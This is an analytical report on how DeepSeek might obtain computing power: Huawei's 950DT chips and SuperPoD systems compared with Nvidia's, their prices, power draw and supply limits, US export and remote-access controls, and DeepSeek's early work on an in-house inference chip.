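A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so the developer splits it across many chips, which have to exchange results for every token. Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them closely enough that software can treat them as one machine.

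The basic unit is a cabinet of 64 chips. According to Epoch AI, sixteen cabinets form a group of 1,024 chips, and another layer of switches joins eight groups into the 8,192-chip Atlas 950 SuperPoD. Xu says the system has 128 computing cabinets and 32 communications cabinets and occupies about 1,000 square meters.

Chips are hard to connect over long distances. Copper cables are reliable and fast but can connect two cabinets at most, while optical cables reach further but fail more often. Huawei says its connection protocol, UnifiedBus, detects a fault on an optical path and switches to another within about 100 nanoseconds, without affecting the software running on the chips. Xu says the connections can reach more than 200 meters, with a delay of 2.1 microseconds between chips in different cabinets.

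Epoch AI reads the connection speed of 2 terabytes per second as the sum of both directions. That would mean each chip can send 1 terabyte per second into the network, but a distant chip may receive data more slowly because the traffic passes through several shared links that may be congested. Nvidia's standard system has only 72 chips, but any of them can communicate with any other at full speed.

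DeepSeek's models may suit Huawei's design better than most models do. Spreading the experts over many chips means each chip holds fewer of them and has more memory left for users' caches. The messages between experts are also very short, so they depend less on bandwidth than on how quickly a chip can send and receive. Epoch AI thinks a large system can make up for weak chips in this case, provided that the software keeps most traffic local. Huawei has not published the network measurements needed to check this.

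DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would fill 2,500 cabinets, or nineteen and a half full SuperPoDs. For inference, DeepSeek could run separate copies of a model on each SuperPoD or on parts of one, so the chips would not all have to work together.

### Four Huawei chips for one from Nvidia

According to Epoch AI's figures, the 950DT has about half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and similar memory bandwidth. The gap between the 950DT and Nvidia's newer chips is larger.

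| | Huawei 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with 4-bit numbers (petaflops) | 2 | 13.5 | 35 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4 | 8 | 22 |
| Connection speed, each direction (terabytes per second) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Chips in one closely linked system | 8,192 | 72 | 72 |

Huawei's own advertising implies much the same gap. Xu said a SuperPoD would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's first Rubin system, but it needs 8,192 chips to Nvidia's 72. By those figures, it takes about 17 Huawei chips to match the computing power of one Nvidia chip.

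Where does this leave Liang's estimate that four Huawei cards equal one from Nvidia? 虎嗅网, the only known source for it, names no model on either side and no date. The article adds that Liang put Huawei two years behind, a kinder judgment than Epoch AI's three to four. The ratio depends heavily on which chips he had in mind:

| Comparison | Huawei chips needed per Nvidia chip |
|---|---|
| 950DT and H100, 8-bit calculation | 2 |
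| 950DT and B300, memory bandwidth | 2 |
| 910C and the chip in Nvidia's GB200 system, 16-bit calculation | about 3.2 |
| 950DT and B300, 4-bit calculation | 6.75 |
| 950DT and Rubin, 4-bit calculation | 17.5 |

The third row is based on Shilov's figures in *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* for a system built from the 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025. Liang may well have meant the pair in that row, because DeepSeek had experience with the 910C, and less mature software could easily raise the ratio from 3.2 on paper to 4 in practice. But 4 is also a reasonable middle value for the 950DT against the B300, where the ratio is 2 for work limited by memory and almost 7 for work limited by calculation, though it is far too generous to Huawei against Rubin.

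By Liang's rule, the 160,000 chips would equal 40,000 Nvidia chips. They would match about 24,000 B300s in 4-bit calculation and 80,000 in memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure is more relevant to decode, which Huawei designed the chip for, although Nvidia's better software would lower that figure.

### What 160,000 chips would cost

On September 10, a few days after Bloomberg's story, Reuters reported that Huawei had raised the indicated price of a 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255). Two unnamed people gave the figure. At that price, 160,000 cards would cost at least 40 billion yuan, or about $6 billion.

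*DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026), drawing on the Taiwanese site TechNews, had already given a much lower estimate of $2.56 billion, assuming $16,000 per chip. The price rise explains only part of the difference. Huawei had raised the price by 20 to 50 percent in two months, depending on the contract, so in July it must have been quoting roughly 167,000 to 208,000 yuan ($25,000 to $31,000). The rest of the gap seems to come from an outdated assumption, possibly that the new chip cost about the same as the older 910C, which Reuters put at just over 110,000 yuan (about $16,400). Epoch AI also guessed low, at around $20,000 per chip, but noted that no authoritative price existed.

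The $6 billion figure is the better basis for a budget, but the final bill could be higher or lower. A buyer of this size might negotiate a discount. But the price covers only the card, not the servers, cabinets and optical network around it, and Huawei may raise it again before the last chips arrive. Every 10 percent change in the price changes the bill by 4 billion yuan.

At these prices, the 950DT costs nearly as much as the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a B300, but DeepSeek cannot buy B300s at that price. An eight-chip B300 server costs about 19 million yuan in China, or some 2.4 million yuan per chip, including its share of the server. Four 950DT cards cost about 1 million yuan, and even seven would cost 1.75 million, before the cost of their servers. Huawei's chip can therefore be the cheaper choice for inference in China, in good part because of export controls.

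### How much of a gigawatt they would fill

Huawei has disclosed no official power rating for the Ascend 950, according to TechRadar's *Huawei Ascend 950 vs Nvidia H200 vs AMD MI300 Instinct*. Huawei's product page mentions a 100-kilowatt power supply, apparently for one cabinet. Divided among 64 chips, this is 1.56 kilowatts each, including a share of the power for the cabinet's ordinary processors, memory and other equipment. The real draw may be lower, since a power supply normally has spare capacity, but the figure leaves out the communications cabinets.

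Shilov's figures offer a check. The 910C system draws about 559 kilowatts for 384 chips with its network and storage, or 1.46 kilowatts per chip. The two values give the following totals for 160,000 chips:

- 250 megawatts of IT power, from the 950DT cabinet
- 233 megawatts, from the older system

The chips would therefore use about a quarter of a gigawatt of IT power. If cooling and other losses add a fifth, the site would draw about 300 megawatts to run them. Even if every communications cabinet used as much power as a computing cabinet, the IT power would be about 310 megawatts. A full gigawatt of IT power would run about 640,000 chips at 1.56 kilowatts each, which is consistent with Bloomberg's statement that the 160,000 chips are only part of the planned capacity.

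Weaker chips also use more electricity for the same work. Shilov gives 145 kilowatts for Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system, or about 2 kilowatts per chip, while four 950DTs would need more than 6 kilowatts. If four 950DTs do the work of one Nvidia chip, DeepSeek's electricity use would roughly triple. DeepSeek can afford that in Ulanqab, where 300 megawatts would cost about 0.9 billion yuan a year, far less than the chips.

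### Who gets the chips

Bloomberg's sources expected Huawei to make no more than the low hundreds of thousands of 950DTs in 2026 and thought DeepSeek's chips could take more than a year to deliver. Huawei also had to supply other customers in China and wanted to export small quantities. Channel Insider reported that DeepSeek had asked Chinese officials to encourage Huawei to deliver faster, which suggests DeepSeek had no guaranteed delivery date.

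Epoch AI arrives at a similar output by estimating how much memory Huawei can obtain. Its median for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips of all kinds:

| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity |
| 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

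Epoch AI stresses that the smuggling estimates are speculative, but on these numbers DeepSeek wants half of one year's production of the 950DT. The model is also based on the 96-gigabyte version. The 144-gigabyte version needs 50% more memory per chip, so the same memory supply would be enough for a third fewer chips.

The shortage dates back to December 2024, when Washington tightened controls on exports of advanced HBM to China. South Korean and American companies dominate the HBM market. According to Reuters, Chinese chipmakers now rely on grey-market memory at several times the price that foreign buyers pay, which adds to the cost of the finished cards. The shortage also affects Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer that raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent over the same two months.

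Chinese memory should gradually ease the shortage. ChangXin Memory Technologies, China's largest memory manufacturer, has started making small amounts of a more advanced type of HBM and plans a large expansion in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). Epoch AI uses estimates that, between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027, the company's monthly HBM production will rise from 30,000 to 55,000 wafers, the silicon discs from which memory chips are cut. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished AI chip, so much of that increase would not reach Huawei's customers until 2028. Cambricon and Alibaba are testing the same memory for their own chips.

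DeepSeek also has to compete with much larger buyers. In April, Liu reported in *DeepSeek's New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei* that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had placed bulk orders for hundreds of thousands of Huawei's upcoming chips to prepare for the launch of DeepSeek's V4. These were probably mostly 950PRs, the version then entering the market, but the two versions share a processor. DeepSeek's success therefore helped create competition for the hardware it needs. Reports in early December that Chinese technology companies were moving their 2027 chip budgets to domestic suppliers also suggest competition for these chips, although the reports' original source remains untraced.

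The roughly 16,000 cards that 虎嗅网 reported for DeepSeek on October 22 are few compared with the more than 100,000 that the big internet companies were getting. It is unclear whether the second figure is for each company or for all of them. The article compares the 16,000 cards with the target of 160,000 950DTs but does not specify whether they are the same model, when Huawei made the allocation or what period it covers. Two full SuperPoDs contain 16,384 chips, close to the reported number, which suggests the cards may be 950DTs. No second source has confirmed the 16,000 figure.

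If the figure refers to the 950DT, the first delivery would cost about 4 billion yuan and need 25 megawatts of IT power. It would fit in a single building of about 40 megawatts, the size that other developers in the region opened first.

The timing of the rest is uncertain because the chip is so new. TrendForce (2026) relayed a Huawei executive's statement in June that the 950DT would reach Huawei's cloud in August, ahead of schedule. TrendForce expected DeepSeek to be among the first companies to deploy it. In September, Reuters still gave the fourth quarter as the official date, and Channel Insider noted that nobody had yet shown the chip working near the scale DeepSeek wanted.

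Slow delivery may do less harm at Ulanqab than it seems, because the buildings will also take time. If DeepSeek has 100 to 200 megawatts of IT power there in early 2028, it can run between 64,000 and 128,000 of these chips and would have to put the rest of the order in leased rooms or storage. The more immediate problem is that DeepSeek needs computing power for a growing number of users before then, and Huawei can supply only a fraction of it.

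## The continued search for Nvidia chips

Nvidia's chips could fill part of that gap. According to a leaked transcript, Liang told investors in May 2026 that buying Nvidia cards was certainly better than leaving DeepSeek's money in the bank. But US export controls keep the best of those cards out of China, and since November they have also restricted renting them abroad. How much of the 150 billion yuan DeepSeek can spend on Nvidia chips therefore depends more on the US and Chinese governments than on the company itself.

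### Nvidia's lead in training

Nvidia's B300 calculates several times faster than Huawei's 950DT, so the same training run needs fewer B300s. Using fewer chips also means fewer connections and fewer faults that can hold up the whole run.

Nvidia's other advantage is software. Programmers use its CUDA platform to write kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, such as matrix multiplication. A fast kernel is fitted to the memory sizes and cores of a particular chip, so a developer who changes chips has to rewrite many kernels, then check that they are still fast and give the same results. The checking matters most in training, where small numerical errors can build up over weeks.

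DeepSeek has a lot of code written for Nvidia chips. Its technical report on the V3 model, from December 2024, describes a training run on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. To work around the slow connections, DeepSeek's engineers wrote some of the code close to the chip's own instructions. That made the H800s more useful, but the code does not run on Huawei chips.

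Liang thinks this obstacle is disappearing. In 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), an edited version of the transcript, he argues that AI can now write much of the missing software. He also points to TileLang, an open-source language from a Peking University team that lets programmers write kernels at a higher level and with less work. Liang expected it to be proven within a year that software was no longer a problem for Chinese chips, leaving production as the bottleneck.

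People in the Chinese computing trade were less optimistic in November. Several told 雷峰网, in *黄仁勋归期悬而未决，买GPU的人已经不敢下单*, that domestic chips were still struggling to gain a place in training, and that model developers would pay extra for Nvidia hardware that could train the most advanced models. Some thought Nvidia's chips could be cheaper even for inference if cost was measured per token rather than per card. All of them spoke anonymously, and some make their living from Nvidia hardware, but their view of training agrees with what Feng reported in June.

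Liang told investors that moving DeepSeek's training to Chinese chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei's first training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Until those chips arrive in quantity and work reliably, DeepSeek has good reason to keep buying Nvidia chips where it can.

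### The leaked meeting

The transcript comes from a closed meeting on May 20, 2026, with investors in the first funding round. It spread on Chinese social media about two months later. 虎嗅网's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026) printed the text with a warning that speech-recognition software had produced it and AI had tidied it without separating the speakers. Names and numbers could be wrong, and 虎嗅网 had no recording to check them against.

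The best confirmation comes from a National Business Daily article, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026). An institution that had invested in DeepSeek told the newspaper that the meeting took place in May and that the content was genuine. DeepSeek did not answer the newspaper's questions. Feng (2026) notes in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that the company did not officially confirm the document.

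On July 25, Bloomberg reported on the consequences in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). It had not verified the text either, but its sources said DeepSeek had told some prospective investors in the second round, who had expected to sign in the coming days, that they would not be doing so. The sources attributed this partly to Liang's frustration at the online reports of his comments. His reaction is indirect evidence that he made the remarks.

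The transcript's general sense is therefore probably reliable, but its individual figures are less so. In one passage, Liang puts China's lag behind the United States at 12 months, then 12 to 18 months, then 6 to 12 months, and finally sums it up as two years.

### What Liang said about the two suppliers

Liang blamed the lag almost entirely on a shortage of computing power. He said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, probably meaning H100s, and that most had arrived in the previous month or two. He estimated that the world's largest models used about 800 billion parameters for each token, while China's largest used only tens of billions. DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the world's largest even if it spent all 50 billion yuan from its first funding round.

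His comparison of the two suppliers also identifies the chips behind his four-to-one estimate:

| | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed to train a model as large as the world's biggest | 50,000 GB300s | 200,000 Ascend 950s |
| Delivery of the systems compared | GB200, third quarter of 2024 | 950 SuperPoD, third or fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Years over which to write off the cost | 5 | 3 at most |

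At the price Reuters reported in September, 200,000 Huawei cards would cost 50 billion yuan, excluding servers and networking. Buying 50,000 Nvidia B300-generation chips at Chinese prices would cost about 120 billion yuan, including servers. Either purchase would support only the training run, because Liang's numbers don't include the computing needed for research.

The difference in lifespan reduces Huawei's price advantage. Spread over those years, four 950DT cards cost about 330,000 yuan a year, while one B300 and its share of a server cost about 480,000. Huawei is still cheaper at four cards to one, but not at about six to one, even before the cost of its servers is included. Liang expected the 950 to be good in 2026, acceptable in 2027, and to use too much electricity after that. Cheap power in Ulanqab might make the chips worth running for longer, but they would still take up space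 and grid capacity that newer chips could use better.

Liang said Huawei's 950 SuperPoD could fully replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems at a somewhat higher price, and that DeepSeek was buying it mainly to help Huawei develop its software. 虎嗅网's summary of the meeting mentions 16,000 Huawei 950 cards. The same number appeared in October as DeepSeek's allocation from Huawei, so the October figure may date back to May rather than describe a new delivery.

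According to English-language accounts of the leak, Liang also referred to "noncompliant" processors. The first publisher of that remark has not been identified. The word alone would not show which rules he meant or whether DeepSeek had bought any such chips.

In 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, which reprints an edited version from Tencent's technology news site, Liang says DeepSeek will buy as many cards as it can get at a reasonable price. Ideally, he would have spent all the money within six months. But cards were so scarce and expensive that he would consider it an outstanding result for the purchasing department to spend 20 billion yuan in 2026, about two fifths of the first round alone.

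### What Washington and Beijing allow

Nvidia needs a US license to sell advanced AI chips to China. For its newest products, this amounts to a ban. In November, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that these products were "simply not for sale" to China.

In January 2026, the Commerce Department made a limited exception for an older chip, the H200. It began to consider licenses case by case, with conditions that included independent testing and a cap on volume. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. It is about twice as fast as Huawei's 950DT at 8-bit calculations and runs CUDA, so DeepSeek could use it for training with much less rewriting of code.

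Chinese buyers also need their own government's approval, because Beijing wants its technology companies to support domestic chipmakers. At the end of January, Reuters cited unnamed sources as saying that Beijing had approved H200 purchases by DeepSeek, on conditions that regulators were still working out. The report did not establish that any chips had reached the company. Because either Washington or Beijing can change its terms, DeepSeek can hardly plan a data center around the H200.

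Even so, DeepSeek still seems to want Nvidia chips. Liang reportedly doubled the second funding round partly because of the price of B300 servers, which would make little sense if DeepSeek planned to buy only Huawei chips. This does not show that the company has bought any B300s.

Changes at Nvidia could matter for China. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). Nvidia has also set up a board committee to oversee national security and export controls. A Chinese provider of computing services told 雷峰网 that Washington would keep tightening supply whoever ran the company.

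### Renting abroad

For years, export controls applied to shipping chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in foreign data centers and use them over the internet. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 restricts such remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is intended to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

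According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, advanced chips now need a license if they are for a data center that provides "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The rule would therefore cover a foreign subsidiary of DeepSeek. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a license now, with an exception for American-owned operators.

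雷峰网 puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. A B300 performs 13,500 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers, or 54,000 units, so the threshold is about 220 B300s, or 27 servers. That is enough for experiments or a small service, but less than half a percent of the 50,000 chips Liang said he would need to train a model of the largest size.

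The rule allows larger rentals only with a license, which the US government can refuse. It also causes problems for the landlords. 雷峰网's sources said that local demand in Malaysia and Thailand was limited and that Chinese customers dominated the market. Some companies were already reconsidering data centers under construction.

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost overseas computing entirely, The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources. DeepSeek would probably be less affected. Liang told investors that it had built all its own clusters, and no public record shows how much computing it rents abroad, if any. The rule mainly closes off one way for DeepSeek to get more Nvidia capacity while it waits for Ulanqab and Huawei.

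Congress may go further. 雷峰网 describes four bills that members of both parties want to add to the annual defense act. They cover export approvals, checks on where chips are, remote access, and sales of chipmaking equipment by American allies. The Washington Sun reported on December 3 that lawmakers were still seeking President Trump's approval for stricter chip controls. A law on remote access would be harder for a later administration to reverse than the November rule. The equipment bill could also affect DeepSeek's alternative to Nvidia, because Huawei relies on Chinese factories that still use foreign machines.

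### The allegations about DeepSeek's supply

American officials have accused DeepSeek of already using chips that the controls were meant to keep from it. In June 2025, a senior official told Reuters that the company had access to large volumes of H100s, which Nvidia may not sell to China without a license. Nvidia replied that, by its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official made a more specific allegation, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300, and that the chips were probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia. The official would not explain how the government got this information. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington criticized the broad use of export controls and the politicization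 of trade and technology, but did not address the allegation.

The location is plausible, since DeepSeek reportedly had training projects in Ulanqab before it planned its own site there. However, neither official spoke on the record or offered public evidence. If Liang's figures are right, most of DeepSeek's 20,000 H-series equivalents arrived too late to be much use in training V4, which came out at the end of April. DeepSeek would then have trained V4 with fewer than 10,000 equivalents of its own. That would be evidence against a very large hidden stock of Nvidia chips, but it would be consistent with a few thousand Blackwells.

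## DeepSeek's own inference chip

Reuters reported on July 7, 2026, citing three unnamed people, that DeepSeek was developing its own inference chip. The chip would give the company a source of computing besides Nvidia and Huawei. The people said the project was at an early stage and that DeepSeek was talking to chip-design companies, foundries and memory makers. One said the work had begun about a year earlier. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

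### What is known about the project

Two of Reuters' sources said DeepSeek had been hiring more chip designers in recent months without advertising the jobs. Two days later, *Why Chinese AI labs like DeepSeek and Zhipu are looking beyond models* (Chen, 2026) in the South China Morning Post reported the same, citing two people familiar with the situation. Both outlets may have spoken to the same people, but the hiring is still the best-supported part of the story.

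*DeepSeek begins in-house AI chip development to cut reliance on NVIDIA* (Wu, 2026) adds that the team covers chip architecture, verification (checking a design for errors) and software, but this is weak evidence. The article relies on Reuters, whose text doesn't contain this detail, and it describes DeepSeek as still looking for its first outside investment three weeks after the first round had closed.

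DeepSeek may have been interested in developing its own chips before mid-2025. Wccftech's *DeepSeek Is Reportedly Exploring To Develop In-House AI Chips* relays a report by the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes that the company was recruiting semiconductor experts to lead such a project. A July 13, 2026 commentary in 虎嗅网 dates the first such reports to February 2025.

The same commentary reviews the 33 jobs that DeepSeek advertised on June 25, 2026. They ranged from compilers to data center planning, but none was in chip design. The commentary concludes that DeepSeek had hardly begun to design, verify or manufacture a chip. The lack of such advertisements is weak evidence if DeepSeek recruits its designers privately. The talks with chip-design companies are better evidence, because they suggest that in July DeepSeek had not yet decided who would do much of the work.

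No known report since then has named a partner, a manufacturing process or a performance target. The team size, budget and timetable are also unknown, and nothing suggests that the chip has reached tape-out, when a finished design goes to the foundry. The November list of DeepSeek's spending plans includes an inference chip but gives no details. 虎嗅网 wrote in July that 60 to 70 percent of the first funding round would go into computing infrastructure and that the plans included an in-house chip, but it cited no source and gave no amount for the chip.

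### Why an inference chip is easier

In training, a chip runs the model forward to make a prediction, then works backward to calculate how to adjust each parameter. It must store many intermediate results for the backward step and use fairly precise numbers. Inference needs only the forward step. Inference requests are also independent of each other, so DeepSeek can move them to other machines if a chip fails. The company could start by sending a new chip a small share of its traffic, then increase that share as engineers fix problems.

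The software would also be a smaller job, because DeepSeek's chip would only need to run DeepSeek's models, while Nvidia has to support almost any program its customers write. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's technical report on the model, mentions that one type of layer runs with only 15 kernels during prefill and 11 during decode. Engineers would have to write and tune each of these for the new chip.

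DeepSeek runs its large-scale services on DeepInfer, inference software that supports both Nvidia and Huawei chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reported the software's release in October. Because DeepInfer already supports two very different kinds of chips, adding a third should be easier than starting from software written for Nvidia alone.

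### Fitting a chip to DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek's complaints about existing chips give some idea of what it might want from its own. In June 2025, it presented a paper at ISCA, a leading computer architecture conference, that listed the problems it had training V3 and recommended changes to chip designers. 虎嗅网 discusses several of them.

DeepSeek developed a number format called LogFMT that was more accurate than the standard 8-bit format at the same size. DeepSeek could not use it in practice because Nvidia's chips had no instructions for it, and converting the numbers back and forth added 50 to 100 percent to the work. A chip with a small conversion circuit would avoid most of that extra work.

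DeepSeek had more success with UE8M0, a format for scale factors. When a model stores numbers in very few bits, a group of them shares a scale factor that restores their proper size. In UE8M0 this factor is always a power of two, so the hardware can apply it by adjusting an exponent instead of doing a full multiplication. DeepSeek adopted the format with its V3.1 model in August 2025 and said it had designed the format for the next generation of Chinese chips. According to a commentary in 虎嗅网, fifteen Chinese chip companies then adapted their products to it. 虎嗅网 also mentioned efficiency gains of more than 300 percent in some tests but didn't say what the tests compared.

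Special hardware could also help with mixture-of-experts routing. For every token, the system has to choose the experts, send the data to the chips that hold them and collect the results. DeepSeek found that 20 of the H800's 132 processing units were moving data instead of calculating. The ISCA paper recommended handing this communication to separate hardware. If that freed all 20 units, the chip could calculate up to 18 percent faster, but this would not close the gap with Nvidia's newer products.

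A designer could also fit the memory to the model. For each new token, V4.1 Flash uses only the entries in a long text's KV cache that seem relevant. Most chips read memory fastest in long continuous runs, so fetching small entries from many places wastes some of their bandwidth. Circuits made for this pattern could waste less. The model also has 196 billion parameters in a lookup table and reads very few of them for each token. These could sit in cheaper, slower memory, leaving the fast memory for data that the chip needs all the time.

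### How memory limits the speed of an answer

Suppose a model uses 16 billion parameters for each token it writes and stores each parameter in one byte. The chip then has to read 16 gigabytes for every token. At 4 terabytes per second, the memory bandwidth Huawei announced for the 950DT, the chip needs 4 milliseconds to read them. One user can therefore receive at most 250 tokens per second, even if the calculations take no time.

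Smaller number formats raise this limit. V4 stores its experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers, or half a byte each, according to *国产化训练从0到1里程碑，战略意义大于性能意义*, a broker's report from April (王, 2026). If the whole model in the example used this format, the chip would read 8 gigabytes per token and could generate 500 tokens per second.

Serving many users together has a much larger effect. In a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the chip can read the parameters once and use them to produce a token for each of 100 users. It then reads 0.16 gigabytes per token instead of 16. The gain from adding users stops when calculation speed becomes the limit. For a chip that performs a million billion calculations per second, that would happen at about 125 users, since each token takes roughly two calculations per parameter.

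A mixture-of-experts model reduces this sharing because different tokens need different experts. According to AMAImedia's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-FP8-GGUF*, a copy of DeepSeek's description of the model, each expert layer in V4.1 Flash has 384 experts and uses six of them per token, plus one that every token uses. The main part of the model has 552 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each output token. That works out to about 7.5 billion parameters that every token uses and about 8.5 billion in the six chosen experts. The table shows how much data the chips would read at one byte per parameter if the experts for each token were chosen at random.

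| Users served together | Read per step, V4.1 Flash (gigabytes) | Read per token, V4.1 Flash (gigabytes) | Read per token, dense model with 16 billion parameters (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 87 | 8.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 439 | 4.4 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 552 | 0.55 | 0.016 |

With ten users, the model rarely sends their tokens to the same experts, so the chips read more than five times as much of the model per step as they do for a single user. With a thousand users, the chips read the whole model at every step, but each expert processes about 16 tokens. The model doesn't actually pick experts at random, so users with similar questions may share experts somewhat more often.

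The mixture-of-experts design is still worthwhile for DeepSeek. With a dense model of 552 billion parameters, the chips would have to read every parameter even for a single user, and they would do about 35 times as many calculations per token. But a mixture-of-experts model needs many simultaneous users to keep the processors busy. Eight chips like those in the example would reach their calculation limit at about 1,000 users with the small dense model and at more than 4,000 with V4.1 Flash. A designer who expects to run only mixture-of-experts models could therefore leave out some calculating circuits and spend the money on memory and connections.

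Each user's KV cache adds to the data the chip must read, and it generally can't be used for anyone else's conversation. Requests that begin with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions, can share one cache for that text. Otherwise, doubling the number of users with equally long conversations doubles the space needed for caches, while the parameters take up the same space.

### What V4.1 Flash's smaller cache changes

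When it announced V4.1 Flash on September 10, DeepSeek (2026) said the model's KV cache needs a quarter of the high-bandwidth memory and an eighth of the SSD storage that the previous generation's did. (SSDs are the drives where a server keeps data for longer periods.) These figures cover only the cache; the model's parameters also need memory, and V4.1 Flash has more parameters than its predecessor.

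*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the steps DeepSeek took to achieve the savings. A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer normally keeps its own cache. In V4.1 Flash, which has 40 layers, several layers share one cache, and the entries are 4-bit numbers. This reduces the part of the cache that grows with the text to 890 bytes per token, or 89 megabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens.

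To save on SSDs, DeepSeek makes a different compromise. It stores the cache of a conversation so that it does not have to process the whole text again when the user returns. The new system no longer keeps on the SSD the part of the cache that covers only the most recent tokens. When that part is needed, the system reconstructs it approximately by reprocessing a short piece of the text. According to the technical report, this has a negligible effect on the quality of the answers.

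According to the announcement, the model also uses only 8 billion parameters per input token, half as many as per output token. The first 20 layers process the prompt, and most prompt tokens skip the full calculation in the other 20. This saves work during prefill but does not explain the smaller cache. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) analyzes a simplified version of this design and finds that it needs as much cache memory as an ordinary model.

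For a chip designer, the benefit depends on how many long conversations the chips must hold at once. The totals below assume one byte per parameter and 100,000 tokens per user. The figure for V4 Flash, the previous model, assumes a cache four times as large.

| Memory needed (gigabytes) | V4 Flash | V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 284 | 552 |
| Caches of 1,000 users | 356 | 89 |
| Total for 1,000 users | 640 | 641 |
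| Caches of 10,000 users | 3,560 | 890 |
| Total for 10,000 users | 3,844 | 1,442 |

At 1,000 users, V4.1 Flash's extra parameters take up all the memory that its smaller cache saves. At 10,000 users, it needs little more than a third as much memory as the other model, a saving equal to the memory of about 25 chips with 96 gigabytes each. If both models store each parameter in half a byte, V4.1 Flash needs about a quarter less memory even at 1,000 users.

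The smaller cache could also let DeepSeek consider a chip without high-bandwidth memory. At 1 terabyte per second, a quarter of the bandwidth in the earlier example, a single user would still get about 62 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. Each chip would serve fewer users at that speed, so DeepSeek would need more chips, but it would avoid the component that Chinese chipmakers find hardest to buy. Huawei made a similar choice when it used slower memory in its 950PR. No report describes DeepSeek's plans for memory beyond the talks with suppliers.

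The smaller SSD storage matters more for the server than for the chip. When a user returns to a conversation, less data has to travel from the drives to the chips, so slower connections are enough, though this requires a little extra calculation.

DeepSeek's rapid progress is also a risk for its chip. A July 15 commentary in 虎嗅网 points out that a specialized chip fixes one way of calculating in silicon for at least two years, while DeepSeek keeps changing its models. For example, in April, V4 alternated between two ways of compressing the cache, one of which combined the results of 128 tokens into one entry. V4.1 Flash had dropped that method five months later, so circuits built for it would now be useless for DeepSeek's newest model. General support for 4-bit numbers and for fetching scattered data is safer, although it gives up some of the advantage of a custom design.

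### Who could make the chip

US rules keep Chinese designers out of the most advanced foreign foundries, according to Reuters. Sohail (2026), in *DeepSeek Looks To Sidestep Huawei As It Begins In-House AI Chip Journey*, therefore expects DeepSeek to use the foundry SMIC's 7-nanometer process, an older generation of technology than the best foreign foundries use. SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, so it has to print them in repeated exposures on older equipment. This takes longer and creates more chances for errors, which lowers the yield, the share of usable chips on each wafer. The choice of SMIC is Sohail's inference, but DeepSeek has few alternatives in China.

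A foreign foundry may not be entirely out of reach. *Exclusive-ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say* (Mo, Potkin and Pan, 2026) reported in February 2026 that ByteDance was negotiating with Samsung over an inference chip. ByteDance hoped to receive samples by the end of March and at least 100,000 chips within the year. Any similar deal for DeepSeek would still have to clear the export controls.

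SMIC has little capacity to spare. According to 虎嗅网, SMIC used 93.1 percent of its capacity in the first quarter of 2026 and raised prices by 5 to 15 percent for products in short supply. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said customers now worried more about delivery times than prices, and that SMIC would expand advanced production only moderately. The commentary cites an estimate that China's 7-nanometer-class lines can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, while demand is about 4.2 million.

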